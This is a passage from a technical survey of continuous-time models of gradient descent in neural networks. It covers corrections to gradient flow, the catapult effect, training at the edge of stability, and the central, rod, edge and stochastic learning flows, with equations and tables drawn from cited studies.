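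With weight decay of strength $\mu$, the flow shrinks $r$ all the way to zero. In gradient descent the two effects balance. The gradient is proportional to $1/r$, so if its length is $c/r$, the decay removes about $2\eta\mu r^2$ per step and the gradient adds $\eta^2c^2/r^2$. They cancel when

$$r^2 = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\mu}}.$$

Miyagawa shows that one correction term is enough for the flow to reproduce this balance. In Miyagawa's runs, however, the weights had not settled into it even after a million steps.

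### The limit of the corrections

On a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. A flow that matches this has to decay at the rate

$$-\frac{\log(1 - \eta\lambda)}{\eta} = \lambda\Big(1 + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2} + \frac{(\eta\lambda)^2}{3} + \dots\Big).$$

The plain flow has the first term, Barrett and Dherin's flow the first two, and each further correction adds one more.

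| $\eta\lambda$ | Factor per step | Matching rate | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $1.054\lambda$ | $1.05\lambda$ | $1.053\lambda$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.386\lambda$ | $1.25\lambda$ | $1.333\lambda$ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $2.558\lambda$ | $1.45\lambda$ | $1.72\lambda$ |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | none | $1.75\lambda$ | $2.5\lambda$ |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | none | $2.25\lambda$ | $4.333\lambda$ |

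This test is exact along one direction in the weight space of Miyagawa's network. Adding the same constant to every weight in the last layer does not change the class probabilities, so only weight decay acts on the average of those weights. With learning rate $\eta = 0.1$ and weight decay $\mu = 0.01$, the plain flow predicts that the average decays at a rate of 0.001 per step, and one correction raises this to 0.0010005. The measured rate was 0.0010005003, which matches the exact value, $-\ln(1 - \eta\mu)$, to every digit shown.

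The series diverges when the step is large enough that $\eta\lambda$ is above 1 in some direction, as Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*. Cutting it off after any number of terms gives a flow that always converges to the minimum of a quadratic bowl. At $\eta\lambda = 2.5$, gradient descent's distance from the minimum grows by a factor of 1.5 with every step, while each extra term makes the flow approach the minimum faster.

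Choosing different coefficients would not fix this. When $\eta\lambda$ is above 1, the iterates land on alternate sides of the minimum. A continuous path along a line must pass through the minimum to reach the other side, but the gradient and every correction built from it are zero there. As Rosca and colleagues explain, the flow stops at the minimum. The formula for the matching rate also has no real value, because it then contains the logarithm of a negative number.

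Numerical analysts call the underlying problem the conditional stability of the explicit Euler method, and Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, still classifies gradient descent this way. In a network, the curvature $\lambda$ differs between directions. With a step size of 0.01, the first correction is accurate to within 0.01% along a direction of curvature 1, but along a direction of curvature 120 the weights jump across the valley at every step. A corrected flow can therefore be accurate in nearly all of a network's directions and still fail to describe the few sharpest ones.

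## Steps above the stability limit: how large step sizes change the kernel (2020 to 2025)

With a fixed kernel, gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Real networks often train well at such step sizes. The loss rises for a while and then falls, and the final kernel differs from the initial one. Gradient flow has no step size, so it does not show this behavior.

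### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained this behaviour with a model they could solve. It is the network of linear neurons from the section on discrete steps, again with one training example whose input is 1. The target is now 0 instead of 1, so the error equals the output, and the exact update rules become

$$f_{k+1} = \Big(1 - \eta\Theta_k + \frac{\eta^2 f_k^2}{n}\Big) f_k, \qquad \Theta_{k+1} = \Theta_k - \frac{\eta f_k^2}{n}\,(4 - \eta\Theta_k).$$

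In a wide network the terms with $1/n$ are negligible at first, so the kernel stays at its starting value $\Theta_0$ and each step multiplies the output by $1 - \eta\Theta_0$. If $\eta$ lies between $2/\Theta_0$ and $4/\Theta_0$, this factor is between −1 and −3, so the output changes sign at every step and grows. Once the output reaches order $\sqrt n$, $f_k^2/n$ is no longer small, and the second rule lowers the kernel at every step. When the kernel has fallen far enough below $2/\eta$, the output shrinks to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because training leaves the region where it started and lands in a flatter one. If $\eta$ is above $4/\Theta_0$, the second rule raises the kernel instead, and training diverges.

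The extra term in the first rule can make the output shrink even while the kernel is above $2/\eta$. But the term shrinks along with the output, so the loss cannot converge to zero until the kernel is below that limit.

The table applies the two rules from a starting output of 1 and a starting kernel of 2, with $\eta = 1.2$, which is above the stability limit of 1.

| Width | Step at which the output peaks | Size of the output at the peak | Final kernel |
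|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 26 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | 266 | 1.22 |

Making the network 100 times wider delays the peak by seven steps and makes it about ten times higher, but it hardly changes the final kernel. The reason is that the width drops out of the rules when they are written for $q_k = \eta\Theta_k$ and $s_k = \eta^2 f_k^2/n$:

$$s_{k+1} = (1 - q_k + s_k)^2\, s_k, \qquad q_{k+1} = q_k - s_k\,(4 - q_k).$$

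Increasing the width only lowers the starting value $s_0$, and exponential growth makes up the difference in a number of steps proportional to $\log n$.

In this model one can also separate the part of the kernel's change that gradient flow misses. If training converges, the final kernel is

$$\sqrt{\Theta_0^2 - \frac{4 f_0^2}{n}}\;\;\prod_k \Big|1 - \frac{\eta^2 f_k^2}{n}\Big|.$$

The square root is the final kernel under gradient flow, 1.99 at width 100 and 1.9999 at width 10,000. The product comes entirely from the finite steps. It is about 0.6 at every width in the table, but close to 1 in stable training at large width.

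### Why the kernel theorem does not cover it

Jacot and colleagues' theorem concerns gradient flow, and Lee and colleagues' version for discrete steps requires a step size below the stability limit. Above the stability limit, an infinitely wide network follows the kernel's prediction for any fixed number of steps and diverges. The kernel starts to fall only after about $\log n$ steps, where $n$ is the width, so taking the width to infinity with the number of steps fixed excludes this change. Lewkowycz and colleagues let the number of steps grow with $\log n$, and the catapult then still occurs at infinite width.

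The weights also move much further than the theorem allows. In this model the kernel is the squared length of the weight vector divided by $n$, so a finite change in the kernel requires the squared length to change by order $n$. At width 10,000, the run in the table moves the weights by at least 31, compared with about 0.7 for a run with small steps. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason. If the weights stayed within a fixed distance of the start, a wide enough network would follow its linearization, which diverges at these step sizes.

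Corrections in powers of $1/n$, such as Huang and Yau's chain of equations, require each term to be smaller than the one before. They do not help here because all the terms are of similar size once the output is of order $\sqrt n$.

After the catapult, the kernel stops changing and the network behaves like a linear model again. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 512 MNIST digits. A linearization around the weights after ten steps matched the network's accuracy for step sizes up to about $4/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel. Kernel regression can therefore describe most of the run, but only with a kernel measured after the large early steps.

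### How far the result extends

Zhu and colleagues replaced a two-layer ReLU network with its second-order Taylor expansion in the weights and proved that the catapult occurs for step sizes between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, apart from narrow margins that vanish as the width grows. Their proof covers one training example, or several with one-dimensional inputs. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) proves that the catapult occurs in two further classes of models by showing that the weights shrink whenever the loss becomes large. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) finds the catapult with the logistic and exponential losses, depending on how the classes separate. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the change in behaviour at $2/\lambda_0$ becomes sharper as the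 network widens, much like a phase transition.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also trained deep networks with the squared loss and stochastic gradient descent, including a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The loss rose and fell within ten steps, and the kernel's top eigenvalue ended below $2/\eta$, as the model predicts. ReLU networks could be trained at step sizes up to about $12/\lambda_0$, which the model does not explain. For a tanh network, the largest workable step size was closer to the predicted $4/\lambda_0$.

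For a fixed number of steps, the most accurate networks were always those trained with step sizes above $2/\lambda_0$. This comparison favours large steps because they cover more training time. With equal training time, the residual network was still most accurate above the limit, but a plain convolutional network was about equally accurate at all step sizes up to the maximum. The catapult may therefore explain part of the gap between networks and their kernels for some architectures, but the evidence that it generally improves predictions is weaker.

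### The Hessian and the kernel

The catapult starts when the curvature is too high at initialization. Curvature can also rise above the limit later in training. For the squared loss, this is nearly the same as a change in the kernel. Let row $i$ of the matrix $J$ again be the gradient of the output on example $i$. The Hessian, with the two parts described in the previous section, is

$$H = J^\top J + \sum_i r_i\, \nabla^2 f(x_i),$$

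and the kernel matrix is $\Theta = J J^\top$. If $\Theta z = \lambda z$ with $\lambda > 0$, then $J^\top J\,(J^\top z) = \lambda\, J^\top z$, so $\Theta$ and $J^\top J$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. In practice the first term dominates the largest eigenvalue. The sharpness is then approximately the top eigenvalue of the NTK. If the loss averages over $m$ examples instead of adding them up, one divides the kernel by $m$.

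In the two-weight model $f = ab$ with target 1, the kernel and the sharpness are equal wherever the error is zero. They can also be close at other points. At $a = 2$, $b = 0$, the error is −1, the kernel is 4 and the sharpness is 4.24.

With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness can fall late in training while the top eigenvalue of the kernel keeps rising. This happens because the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian contains the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, which shrinks as the network becomes confident.

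### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during full-batch training. Their main example is a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training without reaching the stability limit of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

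With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The sharpness settled at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated over short spans but fell over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, the jumps would have kept growing.

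To test whether the step size was holding the sharpness down, they reduced $\eta$ from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again and levelled off near 300.

The same behaviour appeared in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with five kinds of nonlinearity, each trained with the squared loss and with cross-entropy. The step sizes for each network were chosen so that $2/\eta$ was evenly spaced between the starting sharpness and the highest sharpness under gradient flow. The behaviour also appeared in a transformer trained on text, a 20-layer linear network, a small network fitted to a polynomial, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With heavy-ball momentum, the sharpness levelled off near the higher stability limit given earlier. With Nesterov momentum, a variant that evaluates the gradient slightly further along the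 path, it levelled off near a limit below $2/\eta$ (about $1.36/\eta$ for $\beta = 0.9$). With plain gradient steps on small random batches, the sharpness stayed below $2/\eta$ and did not settle at a predictable value, so the $2/\eta$ rule applies only to plain gradient descent with full or very large batches.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge of stability may be a continuing series of small catapults. In a single catapult, the curvature falls once and the kernel then stays fixed. At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening keeps raising the curvature, and the oscillations lower it again.

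### Comparing with gradient flow

To find where these runs leave gradient flow, Cohen and colleagues solved the flow with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than Euler's, and measured its distance from gradient descent at equal training times. For networks with smooth components, the distance stayed close to zero until the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, then immediately began to grow. The ordinary discretization error was small compared with the distance caused by the instability.

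However, the transformer, the 20-layer linear network and some ReLU networks departed from the computed flow from the start. A unique flow may not exist for networks with kinks, but this doesn't explain why the linear network departed, since it has no kinks.

For the standard image networks, the loss became so sharp along the flow that following the flow with gradient descent would be impractical. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach the same training accuracy at a stable step size and at a larger one. The first network trained to 99% accuracy, but for the other two, the flow was too slow to compute beyond the accuracy shown.

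| Network | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness under the flow | Stable steps needed | Larger steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.4 | 2,228 | about 16,600 | 329, at $\eta = 0.16$ |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,462, by 37% accuracy | about 9,900 | 355, at $\eta = 0.16$ |
| Residual network | 1.07 | 761, by 43% accuracy | about 27,000 | 99, at $\eta = 2.0$ |

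Cohen and colleagues also tested how width affects progressive sharpening, using tanh networks in the NTK parameterization. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, over widths from 32 to 1,024, in line with the kernel theorem, which predicts no rise at infinite width. It rose more in deeper networks and with more data. The large increases in the table suggest that practical image networks are still far from the infinite-width limit, or that widening does not have the same effect on them.

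Progressive sharpening does not occur in every run. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained one CIFAR-10 task with ten optimizers for 200,000 steps each, using batches of 4,096 images and step sizes from $10^{-7}$ upwards. They multiplied each step size by the factor by which the optimizer amplifies a constant gradient, which is 10 for momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. When this rescaled step size was small, all the optimizers followed nearly the same path, as the flow predicts. The sharpness in these runs ended below its starting value. At intermediate step sizes it ended above that value, and at the largest it was inversely proportional to the step size.

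The drop at small step sizes occurs partly because these runs cover so little training time. With a step size of $10^{-7}$ and no momentum, 200,000 steps cover a training time of only 0.02, and the loss had hardly fallen in such runs. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar brief dip early in training. At the largest step sizes, the stability limit can be lower than the starting sharpness, which leaves no room for the sharpness to rise.

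### What large steps do to the rest of the kernel

The edge of stability fixes the size of the kernel's top eigenvalue, but what a network learns also depends on which error patterns have large eigenvalues. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this with the kernel target alignment,

$$A = \frac{y^\top \Theta\, y}{\|y\|^2\, \|\Theta\|_F},$$

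where $y$ holds the training targets and $\|\Theta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 1. If the targets lie along the top eigenvector, $A$ is 0.96, and if they lie along one of the others, it is 0.10.

The main experiment trained a four-layer network with a smooth nonlinearity on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using the squared loss. The runs started from the same weights and used different step sizes to reach roughly the same loss. Larger steps led to a higher final alignment, with more of the target in the leading eigenvectors. The same pattern appeared in a vision transformer, two convolutional networks, a language model fine-tuned on film reviews, and runs with random batches.

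The alignment rose mostly while the sharpness fell. The table shows the first oscillations of the four-layer network at a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment per step |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 75 | falls | +0.0029 |
| 75 to 96 | rises | +0.0003 |
| 96 to 102 | falls | +0.0048 |
| 102 to 117 | rises | −0.0014 |
| 117 to 120 | falls | +0.0065 |

The 12 steps with falling sharpness raised the alignment by 0.057 in total, and the 36 steps with rising sharpness lowered it by 0.015. The vision transformer showed the same contrast with smaller changes.

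Jiang and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. Under their assumptions, its kernel is approximately

$$\Theta \approx c^2\, X^\top X + \|v\|^2\, \hat y \hat y^\top,$$

where $c$ measures the output weights, the columns of $X$ are the inputs, $v$ is the signal that the hidden layer produces on the training examples, and $\hat y$ is the target vector scaled to length 1. The first term does not depend on the labels, and the second points entirely in their direction. The sharpness depends mainly on $c^2$, so $c^2$ falls when the oscillations bring the sharpness down.

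Meanwhile $\|v\|^2$ grows. Along the oscillating direction, the first-order part of each step reduces it and the part proportional to $\eta^2$ increases it. Gradient flow has only the first-order part, but above the stability limit the $\eta^2$ part is larger. The ratio $\|v\|^2/c^2$ therefore increases, and the kernel becomes more aligned with the targets. For example, suppose $X^\top X$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and the target lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Raising the ratio from 1 to 4 then raises the alignment from 0.45 to 0.78 and makes the target direction the top eigenvector of the kernel.

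The proof assumes that only one direction oscillates, that the weight matrices have a rank-one form, and that the loss after each spike is no higher than before it. It does not cover nonlinear networks, although a similar ratio rose with the alignment in a two-layer ReLU network.

To test the role of the large steps more directly, Jiang and colleagues ran gradient flow from several points on the time-averaged path of gradient descent in the four-layer network. The flow reached a lower alignment than the averaged path did over the same time. Both started from the same weights and kernel, so the difference comes from the pressure on the sharpness, which the flow lacks.

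Closer alignment between the kernel and the training targets does not guarantee better predictions on new data. In one comparison at equal training time, raising the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the test loss only from 1.211 to 1.199.

Still, a mean-field or other theory of feature learning that lets the kernel change but treats training as a gradient flow leaves out an effect that helps shape the learned features. Computing the flow more accurately does not capture this effect, since the exact flow has the lower alignment. As Marion (2026) notes in *Edge Flow*, gradient flow cannot describe anything that depends on the product of the step size and the sharpness, and several researchers have proposed differential equations that can.

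## Continuous equations for large steps (2022 to 2026)

No smooth path can follow weights that jump across a valley at every step, but the midpoint of the jumps moves slowly. The equations proposed since 2022 describe this midpoint and the size of the oscillation around it.

### Why the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge of stability. Let $S(w)$ be the sharpness and $u$ the Hessian's top eigenvector, scaled to length 1. At a distance $x$ from a point $\bar w$ along $u$, the gradient is approximately

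$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

The middle term produces the jumps and changes sign with $x$, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term comes from the third derivative of the loss, which measures how the curvature along $u$ changes as the weights move. This term contains $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley and pushes the weights towards lower sharpness at each step.

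Let $y = S - 2/\eta$ be the excess of the sharpness over the stability limit, $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ the rate at which gradient flow raises the sharpness, and $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$. Then

$$x_{k+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_k)\,x_k, \qquad y_{k+1} \approx y_k + \eta\,\big(\alpha - \tfrac12\beta x_k^2\big).$$

When the sharpness is above the limit, the oscillation grows until it brings the sharpness back down. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness can rise again. The two effects balance when $|x|$ equals $\delta = \sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$.

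In the continuous version of these rules, $z - \ln z + y^2/\alpha$ stays constant, where $z = x^2/\delta^2$, and this determines the size of the swings. If $\eta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 25$, and the oscillation is a tenth of $\delta$ when the sharpness crosses the limit of 200, the oscillation peaks at about $2.5\,\delta$. The sharpness then swings about 9.5 to either side of 200. At these values of $\eta$ and $\alpha$, small cycles last about 89 steps.

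Movement in the other directions continues, so the weights follow gradient descent on the loss, constrained to keep the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues proved that, apart from the predicted oscillation, the weights stay close to this constrained path for on the order of $1/(\eta\sqrt\alpha)$ steps, roughly one cycle. Their theorem assumes that gradient flow keeps raising the sharpness and that only one Hessian eigenvalue reaches $2/\eta$.

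The agreement lasted longer in experiments. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on sentences from film reviews, all with the squared loss. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained path throughout training, while its distance from gradient flow grew steadily. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled near $\delta$. With the logistic loss, the fourth derivative was sometimes too large for the simple rules, so they needed a more general version. When several eigenvalues reached the limit, the motion looked much more chaotic, and the theory did not cover this case.

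### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided the details of the cycles by averaging over them. Write $w_k = \bar w_k + x_k u$, where $\bar w_k$ is a local average of the weights. Averaging the expansion of the gradient removes the term in $x$ and replaces $x^2$ by its average $\sigma^2$. With time again measured as $t = k\eta$, the averaged weights follow

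$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla S.$$

The size of $\sigma^2$ is still unknown. In experiments the sharpness stops rising at $2/\eta$, so Cohen and colleagues require $dS/dt = 0$ there. By the chain rule, $dS/dt = \alpha - \frac12\sigma^2\beta$, which gives $\sigma^2 = 2\alpha/\beta$. This is $\delta^2$, the balance point of the cycles. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\Big(\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}\,\nabla S\Big),$$

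which is gradient flow without the part of the velocity that would raise the sharpness. If $-\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla S = (10, 0)$, for example, then $\sigma^2 = 0.6$ and the weights move with velocity $(0, 4)$. The loss falls at a rate of 16 per unit of time, compared with 25 under gradient flow. When the sharpness is below the limit, or gradient flow would lower it anyway, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

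If several eigenvalues reach $2/\eta$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$, and the added term becomes $\frac12\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, with $\Sigma$ held fixed in the gradient. Three conditions determine $\Sigma$:

- No eigenvalue of the Hessian rises above $2/\eta$.
- The oscillation involves only eigenvectors whose eigenvalue equals $2/\eta$.
- $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues, as every covariance matrix must.

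The step size enters the central flow only through the limit of $2/\eta$ on the sharpness. A larger step covers more training time but restricts the weights to a smaller region. For the squared loss, the sharpness is nearly the top eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, so the central flow is roughly feature learning with a cap on that eigenvalue. Jiang and colleagues attribute the closer alignment between kernel and targets under large steps to this sharpness penalty.

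The loss along the central flow never rises. Gradient descent has a higher loss, by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\eta$ on average, because its weights sit on the walls of the valley. Adding this term to the central flow's loss closely reproduced the smoothed training curves.

The main test used a vision transformer, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with the squared loss and a step size of 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue followed at about step 3,600. From then on gradient descent stayed near the central flow and moved steadily away from gradient flow. But just after the sharpness first reached 200, the central flow was briefly the worse approximation, because it lowers the sharpness at once, while a real oscillation takes time to grow. When three eigenvalues were at the limit, $\Sigma$ predicted the variance of the oscillation along each eigenvector.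 Networks of several other types gave similar results. Barrett and Dherin's small-step correction improved slightly on gradient flow before the sharpness reached 200 and failed afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues supported the equation with experiments but did not prove it. It became less accurate at larger step sizes, after large spikes in the loss, and with cross-entropy loss. They also warned that it may not work for ReLU networks. Solving it numerically is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. They also derived a central flow for RMSProp, but the method did not yet cover momentum or minibatches.

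### A limit in which the central flow is exact

Letting the step size go to zero cannot justify the central flow, because the sharpness then never reaches $2/\eta$. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, keeps the step size fixed and writes the loss as $L = g + \varepsilon h$, where $g$ has a valley of minima and the small term $\varepsilon h$ slopes gently along it. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, gradient descent follows the gradient flow of $h$ along the part of the valley where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, which is the central flow for this loss.

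The simplest example has two weights:

$$g = \tfrac12\,(y + x)\,x^2, \qquad h = -x - y.$$

Here $y$ is one of the weights. The valley is the line $x = 0$ and its curvature is $y$, so moving down the slope raises the sharpness. With $\eta = 0.3$, $y$ climbs to $2/\eta = 6.67$ and stays there, while $x$ oscillates. The sign of $x$ flips at every step, a cycle of self-stabilization takes about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ steps, and movement along the valley takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, these three timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The distance from the central flow is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it shrinks by a factor of 10 when $\varepsilon$ is 100 times smaller. The "local average", which the original derivation left vague, becomes an average over many cycles, during which the weights hardly move along the valley.

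Berthier obtained this by matching the terms of an expansion in $\varepsilon$ without bounding the remainder, so it is a formal calculation, not a theorem. It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable part of the valley, which can fail. If $h$ is only $-y$, nothing pushes the weights off the valley floor, and $x$ shrinks to almost nothing while the valley is still wide. When the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, there is hardly any oscillation to amplify, so the sharpness rises far above that threshold. By the time the oscillation is large, the correction is so large that training diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some disturbance across the valley, such as a small gradient, noise or rounding error.

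The calculation also explains why the fluctuations persist in real networks. When only one direction is at the limit, the oscillation can settle at the balance point. When several are, the balance generally requires a covariance matrix of rank two or more, but the oscillation at any moment is a single vector, whose outer product with itself has rank one. The vector therefore has to keep changing to produce the required average. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on part of CIFAR-10, the fluctuations shrank while one eigenvalue was at the limit and settled at a higher level once a second eigenvalue reached it.

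### Equations that keep the oscillation as a variable

The central flow omits the first large cycles, which cause the loss spikes at the onset. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, with center $\bar w$ and half-length vector $\delta$. The vector $\delta$ flips at every step, but its outer product with itself, $\Sigma = \delta\delta^\top$, changes smoothly. If $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients at the two ends and one unit of time is one step, the equations are, apart from a small-step correction to the first,

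$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,(g_+ + g_-), \qquad \frac{d\Sigma}{dt} = \frac{\eta^2}{4}\,\big(g_+g_+^\top + g_-g_-^\top\big) - 2\Sigma.$$

Rod flow evaluates gradients at the ends of the rod, so its equations can be exact where a Taylor expansion is not. For the loss $6w^2 - \frac14 w^4$ with $\eta = 0.2$, the curvature at zero is 12, above the stability limit of $2/\eta = 10$. Gradient descent can alternate forever between $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$, and rod flow has a stable state with half-length exactly $\sqrt2$. The central flow formula is undefined at zero because the gradient of the sharpness vanishes there.

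On typical networks, including a three-layer fully connected one, rod flow was about as accurate as the central flow. Regis and Chewi designed it for the steady phase at the edge of stability. Marion found that it fails to reproduce self-stabilization at the onset, and proposed edge flow, with separate equations for the center, the direction $u$ and the size $x$ of the oscillation. With time again measured as $t = k\eta$,

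$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\frac12\,(g_+ + g_-), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = 2\,\big(H - (u^\top H u)\,I\big)\,u, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \Big(S - \frac2\eta\Big)\,x.$$

Here $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients at $\bar w \pm xu$. The middle equation turns $u$ towards the Hessian's top eigenvector, and the last makes the oscillation grow or shrink depending on the sharpness. The sharpness settles at $2/\eta$ through the feedback between $x$ and $\bar w$, rather than through an explicit constraint.

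The table gives the factor by which the oscillation changes in one step if the sharpness stays fixed, as the formulas imply.

| $\eta S$ | Gradient descent | Original rod flow | Edge flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.65 |

Both models give the correct threshold and are accurate near it, where networks usually are during training, but they overestimate the growth far above it.

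Edge flow reproduced the loss spikes and the swings of the sharpness at the onset for a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with $\eta = 0.02$. Marion attributes the small remaining differences to the numerical solution of the equations. The coarsest simulation takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, whereas the central flow requires computing the top eigenvectors and solving an optimization problem at every step. However, edge flow has only one direction of oscillation, and its derivation drops several interactions between the three variables. The starting value of $x$ must also be positive, because if $x$ starts at zero, it stays there and the model reduces to gradient flow, which resembles Berthier's failed example. A larger starting value brings on self-stabilization sooner.

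In November 2026, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived both flows from a function of two points that Litman had introduced earlier that year:

$$A(w, w') = L(w) + L(w') - \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\|w - w'\|^2.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w' = w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, and the derivative with respect to $w'$ gives the step back. Its critical points are therefore the points where gradient descent stops and the pairs between which it alternates. In terms of the center and half-length of the rod, descending on the center and ascending on the half-length gives a new version of rod flow, in which

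$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \frac12\,(g_+ - g_-) - \frac2\eta\,\delta.$$

For a short rod, the right-hand side is $(H - 2/\eta)\,\delta$, so the rod grows at the same rate as in edge flow. On a straight slope the new rod shrinks to zero, while the original rod keeps a half-length of half a step even without oscillation. Regis and Chewi report that the new version corrects an error in the original and follows gradient descent through the onset.

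Replacing the loss with its local quadratic approximation and choosing $\Sigma$ to satisfy the constraint at every moment gives the central flow. Rod flow averages only over the flips from one step to the next, while the central flow also averages over the self-stabilization cycles. The same method gave central flows for momentum and Adam, which the 2024 paper had left out. In a fully connected network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, rod flow and the central flow both followed the weights more accurately than the flow that ignores oscillations.

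### Minibatch training

These equations describe training on the full dataset. The usual continuous model of minibatch training is a stochastic differential equation, which adds random motion to gradient flow:

$$dw = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\eta}\;G^{1/2}\,dB.$$

Here $G$ is the covariance of the minibatch gradient, and $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. With the full dataset, $G$ is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, so the model has no instability at $2/\eta$. More refined versions add small-step corrections like those for gradient flow, and these also break down at large steps.

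Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, follow a whole collection of runs that start from the same weights and draw different batches. Let $m$ be the average of the weights over the runs and $C$ their covariance. Leaving out two terms that involve third derivatives, the equations are

$$D\,m = -\nabla L - \tfrac12\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(CH), \qquad D\,C = -(CH + HC) + \eta\,\langle HCH\rangle + \eta\,G,$$

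where $\langle\cdot\rangle$ averages over batches, the gradient of the trace holds $C$ fixed, and $D = \frac{d}{dt} + \frac{\eta}{2}\frac{d^2}{dt^2}$ approximates the change over one finite step. The average descends on the loss plus a penalty on curvature, which has the same form as in the central flow.

The stochastic differential equation lacks the term $\eta HCH$ in the full-batch case, and the difference is large in steep directions. For a direction with curvature $\lambda$ and $\eta\lambda = 2.1$, gradient descent multiplies the variance between runs by 1.21 per step. Stochastic learning flow gives the same factor to two decimals, while the stochastic differential equation shrinks the variance to 1.5% of its size per step. Near a quadratic minimum with constant gradient noise, the true variance settles at $2/(2 - \eta\lambda)$ times the value that the stochastic differential equation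 predicts. This ratio is 1.05 at $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 at $\eta\lambda = 1.9$. Stochastic learning flow gives the exact variance. With full batches, it also reproduces self-stabilization, and its steady state along the sharpest direction matches the central flow's up to a small term in $\eta$.

Schmid and Murray tested the equations on a two-layer linear network with eight weights, using 800 runs per setting. At large step sizes and small batches, stochastic learning flow predicted the loss curves much better than gradient flow. It overestimated the peak variance between runs, more so for smaller batches. They then trained a nonlinear network with 4,753 weights to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, in groups of 256 runs of 200 steps. The predicted average weights matched the measured ones to within the sampling error of 256 runs. Leaving out the covariance raised the error by a median of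 4% to 13%, depending on the batch size. At low and intermediate noise, the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured variance.

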